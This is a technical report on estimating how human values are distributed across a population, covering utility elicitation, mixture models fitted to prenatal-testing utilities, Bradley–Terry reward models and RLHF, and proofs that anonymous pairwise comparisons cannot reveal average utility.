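# Learning how human values are distributed, and whose preferences an AI system should represent

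## What does it mean to learn a distribution over human values?

People want different things, and they want the same things to different degrees. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on behalf of many people therefore has no single set of human preferences to follow. One proposal is to use surveys, interviews or recorded choices to estimate how values vary across a population, describe the result as a probability distribution, and let that distribution guide what the system optimises. The idea draws on decision theory to put numbers on preferences, on medicine and economics to estimate how those numbers vary, and on the methods companies now use to train language models on human judgements.

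### Utility functions and the standard gamble

A person's utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. An option's expected number is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

A ranking of prospects is not enough for weighing risks, because it doesn't record how much better one prospect is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with two pairs of prospects, one numbered 2 and 4 and the other 0 and 5. An even chance over the first pair averages 3 and an even chance over the second averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers record only the order of the four prospects, the top one could just as well be 10 instead of 5. The second pair would then average 5 and look better, even though nobody's preferences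 had changed.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got that information from lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If the person is indifferent between the two at p = 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. Someone who would give up Bangkok for a small chance of Cardiff evidently thinks Bangkok is only slightly better than Amsterdam.

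This procedure is called the standard gamble, and doctors have also used it for medical decisions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe a typical interview. The patient imagines having a health condition that limits everyday activities. The interviewer asks whether they would take a new drug, given once, that cures the condition p percent of the time and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer repeats the question with different values of p, most often lowering it in small steps, until the answer changes. This value of p is the patient's indifference point. If cure counts as 1 and death as 0, an indifference point of 85 percent gives life with the condition a utility of 0.85. People answer least reliably when p is near their indifference point, which is where the interviewer needs them to be accurate. The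 order of the questions also affects the final number.

The choice of 0 and 1 as the ends of the scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. These numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1, and they describe the same preferences. In general, multiplying a utility function by any positive constant and adding any other constant doesn't change the preferences it represents, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

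This freedom is harmless for one person but a serious problem for a population, because two people's utilities have no common unit. You and I might both be indifferent at p = 3/4 even though, in the encyclopedia's illustration, Cardiff is a dream come true for me and only the best of a bad lot for you. We could even give the same answers to every possible gamble. Setting everybody's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 makes the numbers look comparable, but that comparability comes from the convention, not from anything people revealed. Judging whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss is an interpersonal comparison, and standard gambles can't provide one, however many people answer.

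It is also unclear whether people have utility functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which means that a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Another is completeness, which requires the person to be able to compare any two options. Completeness is plausible for investment portfolios, but less so for a choice the encyclopedia raises, between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Most of the work on learning distributions assumes that each person has a utility function, but the doubt matters here because this choice is closer than a choice between holidays to what most people mean by "values".

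### Value learning

In value learning, an AI system infers what to optimise from evidence about people instead of being given a fixed objective. Dewey (2011) proposed an early formal version in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey started from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Dewey argued that maximising reward is not a human goal, so a very capable agent of this type would often act in ways that conflict with people's goals.

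Dewey's alternative has no single utility function at the start. It has "a pool of possible utility functions", in the passage that LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, quotes in its overview of the subject. Each function in the pool has a probability, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed so far. To value a possible course of events, the agent works out how good it would be according to each function in the pool, multiplies by that function's probability, and adds up the results:

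value of history h = sum over all U of P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete record of actions and observations, U is one candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given that record. The agent chooses the action whose consequences have the highest expected value. The sum weights each utility function by its probability, so a function that the evidence has nearly ruled out gets almost no weight.

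Dewey added the condition that the designers must give the agent "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about the utility function. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. The formula doesn't specify whether a purchase, a vote or a survey answer is evidence of what someone values, or how strong that evidence is. Designers have to decide this before the agent learns anything.

The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the boldest version of the idea, in which an AI system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximises it. A system that had learned what people care about could, if it were the more capable optimiser, do better for them than they could themselves, whereas one that imitated them could at best match what they do. The essay offers this only as a definition of the behaviour one would want, and it assumes unlimited computing power and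 data. Without those, a system might act before its estimate of the utility function had settled, or meet situations so unlike its evidence that the function no longer applied.

### Credence and population share

So far, "distribution" has meant a set of probabilities inside an agent. It can also mean how values vary across a population. An example that will recur in this report distinguishes the two meanings. A hundred people face three options. Sixty of them value A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. The other forty rank the options in the reverse order.

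| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty people | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Forty people | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average over all hundred | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The average for A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the other two follow in the same way.

If the distribution describes a population, the 60 percent is the share of people who hold the first utility function, and a researcher could know that share without any uncertainty. On Dewey's reading, there is one right utility function, and the 60 percent is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that it is the first. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) takes this second view when it seeks a distribution over "the parameters of the true reward function". *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) does too, giving each moral theory a credence that represents how strongly the agent, or its designer, believes it.

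Both readings produce the same averages, which is why people confuse them, but more evidence affects them differently. Further questions should push a credence towards 0 or 1, and an agent that became certain of the first function would score A at 1 and C at 0. Asking the hundred people more questions only confirms that sixty hold one set of values and forty hold another.

The readings also have different implications for what an agent should do in the meantime. An agent that is unsure of the true reward has reason to hold back. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* describes such an agent as balancing learning more about the reward, keeping its ability to pursue the true reward later, and acting for immediate gain. If the distribution instead describes a population that disagrees, there is no hidden true reward to discover, so waiting only helps to measure the shares more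 accurately. Choosing A is then not a gamble, because sixty people are certain to get their best outcome and forty their worst. Whether the same average should decide both cases depends on what the objective should be, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

We can legitimately turn shares of a population into credences about one of its members. Chajewska, Koller and Parr wanted to advise a new patient without a long interview, so they proposed starting from the distribution of utility functions among earlier patients. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) had shown how to estimate such a distribution from a database by treating the population as a mixture of subpopulations. In the example, a newcomer chosen at random from the hundred has a 60 percent chance of holding the first utility function, and we revise that figure after each answer the newcomer gives. This is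 sound because the belief concerns one particular person, who has one particular utility function. It does not justify the much larger step from "60 percent of people hold this utility function" to "this utility function is 60 percent likely to be the right one for everybody".

Economists also read the distribution as describing a single person whose preferences vary from one occasion to the next. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) notes that this reading and the population reading are often used interchangeably. A log in which A is chosen over C 60 percent of the time could come from sixty people who always pick A and forty who never do, or from a hundred people who each pick A 60 percent of the time.

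The bottom row of the table reflects common practice. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey describe some form of weighted average of individual utilities as the dominant approach to judging policies in economics, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025), on training language models, targets the users' average utility function. By that standard, A wins narrowly. Boutilier (2003) pointed out that decisions made by averaging over a distribution of utility functions are sensitive to precisely how one represents each function, and the table's 0-to-1 scale is one such choice. Later sections change the scale, the rule for combining utilities and the mix of people, and the winner changes with them.

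### From comparisons to a trained model

Standard gambles are slow and tiring, and the companies that train language models do not use them. These companies mostly collect pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that this method is appealing because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it. When annotators rank several responses at once, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Each comparison records which response the annotator preferred but not how strongly, so someone who finds A slightly better than B leaves the same mark as someone who finds B intolerable.

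To get from such marks to numbers, researchers need an assumption about how choices arise, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y a score r(y), and makes the probability of choosing one response over another depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(y chosen over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

When two options have equal scores, the probability of choosing either is one half. With a gap of 1, the person chooses the higher-scoring option about 73 percent of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95 percent. The model treats the person as if they add a random amount to each score at every comparison and pick the higher total, so the same person can choose differently each time. If one of the sixty people above followed this model, with the utilities in the table as scores, that person would choose A over C only 73 percent of the time.

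A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers fit it by adjusting its parameters to make the comparisons they collected as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. In practice they minimise a penalty, log(1 + e^(−gap)), summed over all comparisons, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. The fitted model then has to score new responses to new prompts, for people who were never annotators. As Halpern and colleagues observe, this approach implicitly treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. But the data come from a population in which different shares of people hold different preferences.

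Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to adjust the language model's policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. It trains the policy to score well on the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. A higher setting of β makes this penalty weaker. In the ideal case, the trained policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × score), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that a reward model gave A, B and C their average utilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and that the original policy produced each a third of the time. With β at 10, the trained policy produces A about 67 percent of the time, B 24 percent and C 9 percent. With β at 50, A's lead of 0.1 over B is enough for the policy to produce A more than 99 percent of the time, so the forty people who wanted C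 almost never see it.

None of these methods began as a way to measure what a population values. The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes them as aimed in practice at performance on specific skills rather than calibration to specific values.

The example also assumed that the sixty-to-forty split and each side's utilities were known. In practice somebody has to find these out, and it is unclear whether the available data can show them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 result that if each user supplies a single comparison, no amount of data recovers the population's average utility. Even if the distribution were known perfectly, somebody would still have to decide how to combine its utility functions into one objective, and people's answers don't show how one person's utilities compare in size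 with another's. Somebody also has to decide whether the hundred people are the annotators, the system's users, or everyone its behaviour affects.

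## How is the distribution estimated from a database of elicited utilities?

Chajewska and Koller developed their method for deciding whether to test a fetus for a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome. The two available tests, chorionic villus sampling (CVS) and amniocentesis, both raise the risk of miscarriage. CVS raises the risk more, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. The right choice for a woman depends on how bad she thinks each possible result would be.

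Each outcome combines five attributes: which test the woman had (if any), whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy ended in miscarriage or termination, what she knew about the fetus's condition, and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes, or 66 after removing the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so eliciting one woman's full utility function would take most of a working day. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

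They proposed treating the utility of an outcome as a random variable, as a statistician might treat height. Nobody knows the next patient's utility for a miscarriage after CVS, but earlier patients' answers show how common each value is. The distribution has to cover all the outcomes jointly. A woman who gives a low utility to one outcome involving a miscarriage will probably give low utilities to others, and regularities like this make a few answers informative about the rest.

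### Describing a utility function with fewer numbers

The first step is to replace the list of 66 or 108 utilities with a shorter list of weights. Each person's utility function becomes a weighted sum of fixed "basis functions", which are the same for everyone:

u(o) = w₁h₁(o) + w₂h₂(o) + … + wₘhₘ(o)

Here o is an outcome, each h is a basis function of the outcome's attributes, and the w's are the person's weights. For an attribute with two values, one basis function equals 1 for both values, and the other equals +1 for the first value and −1 for the second. Multiplying basis functions of different attributes gives functions that depend on several attributes.

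Suppose that only two attributes mattered, and that a woman had these utilities:

| | Later pregnancy possible | Later pregnancy impossible |
|---|---|---|
| No pregnancy loss | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Pregnancy loss | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Let L be +1 if there is no loss and −1 if there is, and let F be +1 if a later pregnancy is possible and −1 if it isn't. Her utility function is then 0.6 + 0.3L + 0.15F − 0.05LF. The last term is needed because the two attributes interact. Being unable to conceive later lowers her utility by 0.2 if there is no loss and by 0.4 if there is. If the weight on LF were zero, the function would be additive, meaning each attribute would contribute the same amount whatever the value of the other.

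Leaving out the products of attributes that don't interact reduces the number of weights below the number of outcomes. In one example from the paper, four attributes with three values each produce 81 outcomes. If the only interactions are between the second and third attributes and between the third and fourth, 17 weights are enough. Earlier researchers had looked for purely additive utility functions in medical databases and rarely found them, so Chajewska and Koller allowed the sets of interacting attributes to overlap.

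When sets of attributes overlap, the same total utility can be split into parts in more than one way. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) gives a small example. If utility is the sum of one function of attributes 1 and 2 and another function of attributes 2 and 3, we can add any function of attribute 2 to the first part and subtract it from the second. The total stays the same, but the parts can change so much that their order reverses, so we can't interpret one part alone. Chajewska and Koller's basis avoids this ambiguity because a function that two sets share, such as one of attribute 2 alone, enters the sum only once. Each total then corresponds to exactly one list of weights.

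The paper uses "cluster" for both a set of interacting attributes and a group of people. The paper is easier to follow if the group of people is called a "subpopulation" instead.

### Subpopulations and noisy answers

The second step is to describe how the weights vary from person to person. Chajewska and Koller assume that each person belongs to one of a few subpopulations, or types. Nobody observes the type. The database contains only answers, and the method has to work out who probably belongs with whom. For a person drawn at random, the model has three layers:

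- type: P(T = t) = θₜ
- weights, given the type: w ~ Normal(μₜ, Σₜ)
- answer about outcome o: uₒ = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(o) + noise, where noise ~ Normal(0, σₜ²)

The first line gives the share of the population in each subpopulation. In the second, the weights within a subpopulation follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, in several dimensions. Its mean μₜ is the typical member's list of weights, and its covariance matrix Σₜ describes how much members differ and which weights tend to be high or low together. The third line models a person's answer as their utility for the outcome plus random error, because elicitation is tiring and people misjudge. Each subpopulation can also have its own pattern of interactions, so two attributes can interact for some people and not for others.

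This is a mixture model, a distribution made of several component distributions. Here, each subpopulation has one Gaussian component, and the components' weights θₜ sum to one.

Suppose that we knew all these parameters and had one person's answers. For each type, the most probable list of weights is the one that minimises

(1/2σₜ²) Σₒ (uₒ − Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(o))² + ½ (w − μₜ)ᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ (w − μₜ)

The first term penalises weights that fail to reproduce the person's answers. The second penalises weights that would be unusual for that type. When answers are very noisy (σₜ² is large), the first term counts for less and the estimate moves towards the type's average. The model therefore partly discounts a strange answer as a probable mistake, but many strange answers in the same direction still shift the estimate. In tests on artificial data, this estimate was closer to the true weights than one that used only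 the person's own answers.

### Fitting the model when nobody knows the types

If we knew each woman's type and weights, we could average within each type to get the parameters, but estimating her type and weights requires the parameters. Chajewska and Koller therefore use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm that starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the women's types and weights and updating the parameters.

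In the expectation step, the algorithm takes the current parameters as correct. For each woman it computes the probability of each type given her answers,

P(t | answers) ∝ θₜ × P(answers | t),

and a Gaussian distribution over her weights for each type. In the maximisation step, it re-estimates the parameters from everybody, and each woman counts towards a type in proportion to her probability of belonging to it. A woman who is 80 percent likely to be of the first type counts as 0.8 of a person there. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

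Missing answers need no special treatment. The expectation step uses whatever answers a woman gave, and her distribution over weights is wider when she gave fewer. The algorithm doesn't fill each gap with a single best guess, which would make the population look more uniform than it is.

When a subpopulation contains only three or four people, the Gaussian fitted to it can be far too narrow. Chajewska and Koller therefore give the parameters a prior distribution, which works like data from imaginary earlier patients. If the prior for a subpopulation's mean counts as 5 people and 10 people in the database are assigned to that subpopulation, the new mean is one third of the prior mean plus two thirds of the average for those 10 people.

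There remains the choice of which attributes interact within each subpopulation. Adding interactions always improves the fit to the existing data, so fit alone would favour the most complicated structure. The method instead scores each structure s by its marginal likelihood:

P(data | s) = ∫ P(data | ψ, s) P(ψ | s) dψ

Here ψ stands for all the parameters, and the integral averages the probability of the data over every value they could take, weighted by the prior. A complicated structure spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it scores well only if simpler structures do badly on this dataset. The integral is intractable when types are hidden, so Chajewska and Koller use an approximation by Cheeseman and Stutz, which scores a completed version of the dataset exactly and then corrects for the information the completion added. A search program adds or removes one attribute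 at a time, refits the model by EM, keeps any change that raises the score, and restarts from random points to avoid getting stuck.

### What 51 women's answers could support

The data came from a study that Miriam Kuppermann led among women attending a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Chajewska and Koller used the 51 of its 70 subjects who had finished the whole interview. Each woman had valued 22 outcomes, and the model treated her utilities for the others as missing. The women had valued each outcome both by standard gamble and on a visual analogue scale, where a person marks a point on a line between the worst and the best outcome. The two methods are known to give very different numbers for the same person, so Chajewska and Koller treated the results as separate databases and fitted a model to each. This gave two estimated distributions of utility for the same women, and the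 statistics can't show which was closer to what they valued.

The search covered models with one, two and three subpopulations, and a model with three scored best in both databases. Models with several subpopulations scored substantially higher than models with one, and higher still when the subpopulations could differ in which attributes interacted. The models also linked pregnancy loss with Down's syndrome and with future pregnancy. The link with future pregnancy makes sense because a miscarriage may be easier to bear for someone who expects to conceive again.

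Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997) give some independent reason to expect such interactions in their own analysis, *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*. They asked 121 pregnant women to value both whole sequences of events and the separate events in them. A woman's score for a sequence was hard to predict from her scores for its parts. The average score across women was much easier to predict. On the visual analogue scale, regressions explained 82 to 85 percent of the variation in the averages. So a database can be good enough for estimating the population's mean utilities but poor for reconstructing any individual's.

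Chajewska and Koller wrote that the database was too small to show the true structure of the women's utilities, so the three subpopulations may not be reliable. Their tests on artificial data suggest how many samples the method needs. They created populations with known utility functions over only 12 outcomes, drew samples from them and checked what the method recovered. With one subpopulation, the method always found the right structure when given enough samples. It needed at most 2 samples when the true utility function was additive, 100 to 750 when some attributes interacted, and 200 to 500 when all of them did.

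With two subpopulations the results were much worse. Given 10 to 100 samples, the method always reported one subpopulation in which every attribute interacted and one in which none did, whatever the true structure was. It took 1,000 to 5,000 samples to recover the structure with at most one attribute wrong. The prenatal database had 51 people, a more complicated set of outcomes and three supposed subpopulations. Judging by the paper's own tests, the details of the three structures could easily be artefacts of the method.

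The number three is also doubtful. It was the largest number the search allowed, so four might have scored higher. There is also a more general problem with counting subpopulations this way, which *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves for Bayesian mixture models. If the real groups don't have the shape the model assumes, the probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow, because the model adds components to fit smaller and smaller departures from that shape. The shape assumed here is Gaussian, which can't be exactly right because utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian has no upper or lower limit.

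A mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution, so the fitted model may predict the next woman's answers well even if its components correspond to no real groups. Whether the groups are real matters a lot, however, if somebody treats "the three kinds of patient" as a fact about the population and gives each kind a say.

### Using the distribution to advise a new patient

The adviser uses the fitted distribution as the prior for a new patient's utilities before she has answered any questions, then updates it with each answer.

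In an invented example, 60 percent of earlier patients were of type 1, and their utility for an outcome X averaged 0.8. The other 40 percent were of type 2 and averaged 0.5. Within each type, true utilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, and elicitation adds error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before a new patient answers any questions, the best estimate of their utility for X is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

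She answers 0.6. That is 0.2 below type 1's average and 0.1 above type 2's, so someone of type 2 is about 2.1 times as likely to give this answer as someone of type 1. The odds of type 1 against type 2 were 60 to 40 and are now about 41 to 59. Within each type, the population's spread and the elicitation error are equally large, so the estimate lies halfway between the type's average and her answer, which is 0.7 if she is of type 1 and 0.55 if she is of type 2. Weighting these by the new probabilities gives 0.61, slightly closer to the population average than her answer was.

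The update also changes the estimates for outcomes that nobody has asked her about. Suppose type 1 patients give a second outcome, Y, a utility of 0.3 and type 2 patients give it 0.7. Her expected utility for Y rises from 0.46 before the question to 0.53 after it. Being able to update these other estimates is the main benefit of learning the whole distribution rather than a separate average for each outcome.

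Chajewska and colleagues used the same method to choose the next question. Because the interview is meant to inform a decision, they measured each question by its value of information, which is how much it is expected to improve that decision. In the example, suppose the patient must choose between a treatment with a utility of 0.5 for her whatever her type and one that leads to Y. Y is the better choice, with an expected utility of 0.53. If one more question could reveal her type for certain, there would be a 41 percent chance of learning that she is of type 1 and switching to the 0.5 treatment, and a 59 percent chance of confirming that Y has a utility of 0.7 for her. Her expected utility with the question is therefore 0.62, so the question's value is about 0.08. A question has no value if its answer could not change the recommendation, however uncertain the answer is.

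The program asks one standard-gamble question at a time. For each question, it chooses the outcome and the probability p, and the outcome may change from one question to the next. It plans only one question ahead because planning whole sequences would take too much computation. It stops when the expected loss falls below a threshold. The loss is how much worse the patient would do under the current recommendation than under the strategy that is best for her own utility function.

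In tests on the 51 prenatal utility functions, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 of utility on the 0-to-1 scale. With a stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9 questions and lost 0.015 or less on average. Some losses were much larger than average, including one of 0.28 under the looser threshold. The questions were easier than those in an ordinary standard gamble, because the values of p averaged 0.21 away from the patient's indifference point.

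The results reported for these tests used a single Gaussian with no correlations between outcomes, rather than the three subpopulations, because the database was "too small to allow reliable learning of more complex densities". The good results therefore show that a rough model of the population can work well when combined with well-chosen questions, but they are not evidence that the subpopulations were real.

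An interview can also start without a fitted distribution. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2001), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, proposed finding the earlier person whose preferences are closest to the new person's answers so far, and using that person's utilities as a default. They define the distance between two people as the probability that the two would disagree about which of two randomly chosen prospects is better. This avoids any assumption about how utilities are distributed in the population, but a default taken from one person doesn't come with the measure of confidence needed to calculate the value of information.

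Recent systems for personalising AI assistants again use a population prior. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn from complete profiles how people's preferences about an assistant's answers correlate. For example, users who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. One version of their model is a mixture over user types, and the system asks the question that is most informative about the user's type. After at most five questions, its answers matched simulated users' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, against 68.5 percent for a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the gain came from the learned population structure, and choosing the questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation.

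*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with real World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain. The system predicts a person's remaining answers on subjects such as religion, immigration and trust. It stopped after 6 percent of the questionnaire and achieved 94 percent of the improvement that the full set of answers would have given.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, indirectly measured how many people a useful prior needs. They asked a language model to guess how a person would make trade-offs, such as money against travel time, and compared its guesses with priors estimated from surveys of different sizes. The survey gave the better prior once it included 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset, as judged by the probability assigned to people's actual choices. With 25 people, the survey's estimate of the average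 preference was at least as good as the language model's on all seven datasets. As in the prenatal results, a few dozen people are enough to locate the centre of a distribution, although the artificial tests needed thousands to recover its parts.

This work on priors was meant to help each person get what they want. Chajewska and colleagues argued against the clinical habit of using one "universal" utility function for all patients, which had led doctors to recommend testing to every woman over 35. Their analysis showed that the best course depended heavily on the woman's attitude to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome. The population's distribution only fills in for answers a patient hasn't given yet, and her own answers gradually replace it. Neither of the two papers from 2000 combines the women's utilities into one objective, and a doctor advising one patient at a time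 doesn't need a combined objective.

Faster interviews may make the prior less necessary. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* describes an online survey that built a full set of utilities for each of 50 people in Britain, in about seven minutes each. These utilities predicted 80 percent of the participants' choices in a separate task. The tool was first meant to average the individual sets into a public one. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* proposes using it during a consultation to generate a patient's own set for use in that patient's decision.

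### Starting from rankings and choices

Many databases contain no utilities, only records of what people ranked or chose. Two other traditions estimate a distribution from data like these.

Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, estimate the distribution of utilities from the proportions of people who gave each response. They generate many simulated stakeholders with random utilities, compute how each would respond, and then reweight them until the weighted responses match the real ones. Their illustration has ten simulated stakeholders, each with a starting weight of 0.1. When asked to pick a favourite among three options, two pick the first, three the second and five the third. The real proportions are 50, 30 and 20 percent, so the two who chose the first option go up to 0.25 each, the next three stay at 0.1, and the last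 five drop to 0.04. Reweighting to match a second question means the weights no longer match the first, so the procedure alternates between the two questions until both match, which takes 17 rounds.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to state a number, and it doesn't assume Gaussians or subpopulations. Many different distributions could reproduce the same proportions, so it selects the one that departs least from the random starting population. The analyst's initial assumptions therefore remain wherever the responses don't contradict them. The procedure also needs everyone's utilities on a common scale. Neslo and Cooke assume that all stakeholders rank two outcomes the same way, and set these to 1 and 0 for everybody. Like the best-and-worst scale, this is a convention and not an interpersonal comparison.

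Neslo and Cooke applied the method to 19 people who had ranked 17 states of health in overlapping groups of five. Thirteen of the 19 were consistent wherever the groups overlapped. A simple model, in which each person puts different weights on six aspects of health such as pain and mobility, reproduced the consistent people's rankings well. Neslo and Cooke then tested the model on data it had not seen, which they complain is almost never done in this field. They fitted it to the more popular rankings and predicted the less popular ones. The individual predictions were poor, and only their averages were roughly right. They treat the distribution as the final product and reject any search for "the" utility function of a group as "a fool's errand", arguing that rational people have no reason to converge on one.

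Economists usually start from individual choices and use the mixed logit model. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, write the probability that someone picks option i as

P(i) = ∫ [e^(xᵢ·α) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ·α)] dG(α)

The x's describe the options, for instance a car's price and range, and α lists how much a person cares about each feature. The part in square brackets is the probability that a person with tastes α makes a given choice. With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry formula. G is the distribution of tastes in the population, and the integral averages the choice probability over G. If G allows only a few possible values of α, economists call the model a latent class model. It treats the population as a mixture of groups whose members share the same tastes. To fit the model, a computer draws many values of α from a trial version of G, averages the resulting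 choice probabilities, and adjusts G until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

In the example of the hundred people, the sixty who value A at 1 and C at 0 would choose A over C 73 percent of the time, and the forty with the reverse values would do so 27 percent of the time. Together, they would choose A 0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 27 ≈ 55 percent of the time.

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of practically any population of utility maximisers as closely as desired. This is a strong reason to use it, since the logit formula alone is quite restrictive. However, the theorem doesn't specify which family of distributions to try for G or how complicated G has to be. It also leaves open whether the data can identify G, meaning single out one distribution of tastes. For example, a hundred identical people who each preferred A to C by about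 0.19 would choose A in the same 55 percent of cases.

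## What do choices between two options reveal about the distribution?

Most data on preferences about AI systems are as ambiguous as that 55 percent, because they are pairwise comparisons with very few answers from each person. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* points out that this is fewer than three votes per user on average. Developers also typically don't keep the identifiers that would link one person's answers, according to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026).

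With unlimited data of this kind, a researcher learns how often each option beats each other option:

win rate of A over C = average over all people i of F(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(C))

Here uᵢ is person i's utility function, and F converts the difference between two utilities into the probability that the person chooses A. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the formula given earlier, whose graph is S-shaped.

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between A and C. In another population, half the people prefer A by 2 units and half prefer C by 2 units. The indifferent people choose A half the time. In the divided population, people who prefer A choose it 88 percent of the time, and people who prefer C choose A 12 percent of the time. The average is also 50 percent, so surveying more people would never distinguish the two populations.

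Asking each person twice distinguishes an indifferent population from the divided one. A person's two answers agree 50 percent of the time in the indifferent population and 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79 percent of the time in the divided one. But the researcher has to know which answers came from the same person, and anonymous data don't include that.

### Why the win rate doesn't fix the average

The average utility difference is zero in both of those populations, so confusing them wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the average. In other cases, the average is ambiguous too. The table shows two populations of a hundred people that are mirror images of each other.

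| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Eighty people | Prefer A by 0.4 (choose A 60% of the time) | Prefer C by 0.4 (choose A 40% of the time) |
| Twenty people | Prefer C by 2.2 (choose A 10% of the time) | Prefer A by 2.2 (choose A 90% of the time) |
| Win rate of A | 50% | 50% |
| Average utility of A minus C | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| One person's two answers agree | 58% | 58% |
| One person chooses A three times in a row | 17% | 20% |

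C has the higher average utility in the first population and A has it in the second, but the win rates are identical because F flattens out as preferences get stronger. Increasing the utility difference from 0 to 1 raises the chance of choosing the better option by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 3 to 4 raises it by only 3. If the twenty people in the first population preferred C twice as strongly, A's win rate would fall by less than 2 points, but the average utility difference would go from −0.12 to −0.56.

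Halpern and colleagues explain that the same thing can happen with any F that isn't a straight line. This includes the case where people always choose the option they prefer, because an option's win rate is then just the share of people who prefer it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous preferences can't reveal the average reward, and credits earlier proofs to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell and to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang.

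### How many times to repeat a question

In the table, asking each person twice doesn't help, but asking three times does. Aiyer and Shao prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that no fixed number of repeats is enough for every population. For any d, they construct two populations that give the same pattern of answers when everyone answers the same question d times, but differ in which option has the higher average utility.

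Suppose someone chooses A with probability p each time. The probability that they choose A on w particular occasions out of d, and C on the others, is p^w × (1 − p)^(d−w). Multiplied out, this contains no power of p higher than p^d. So however many people answer, d repeats reveal only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. The person's utility difference depends on every power:

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

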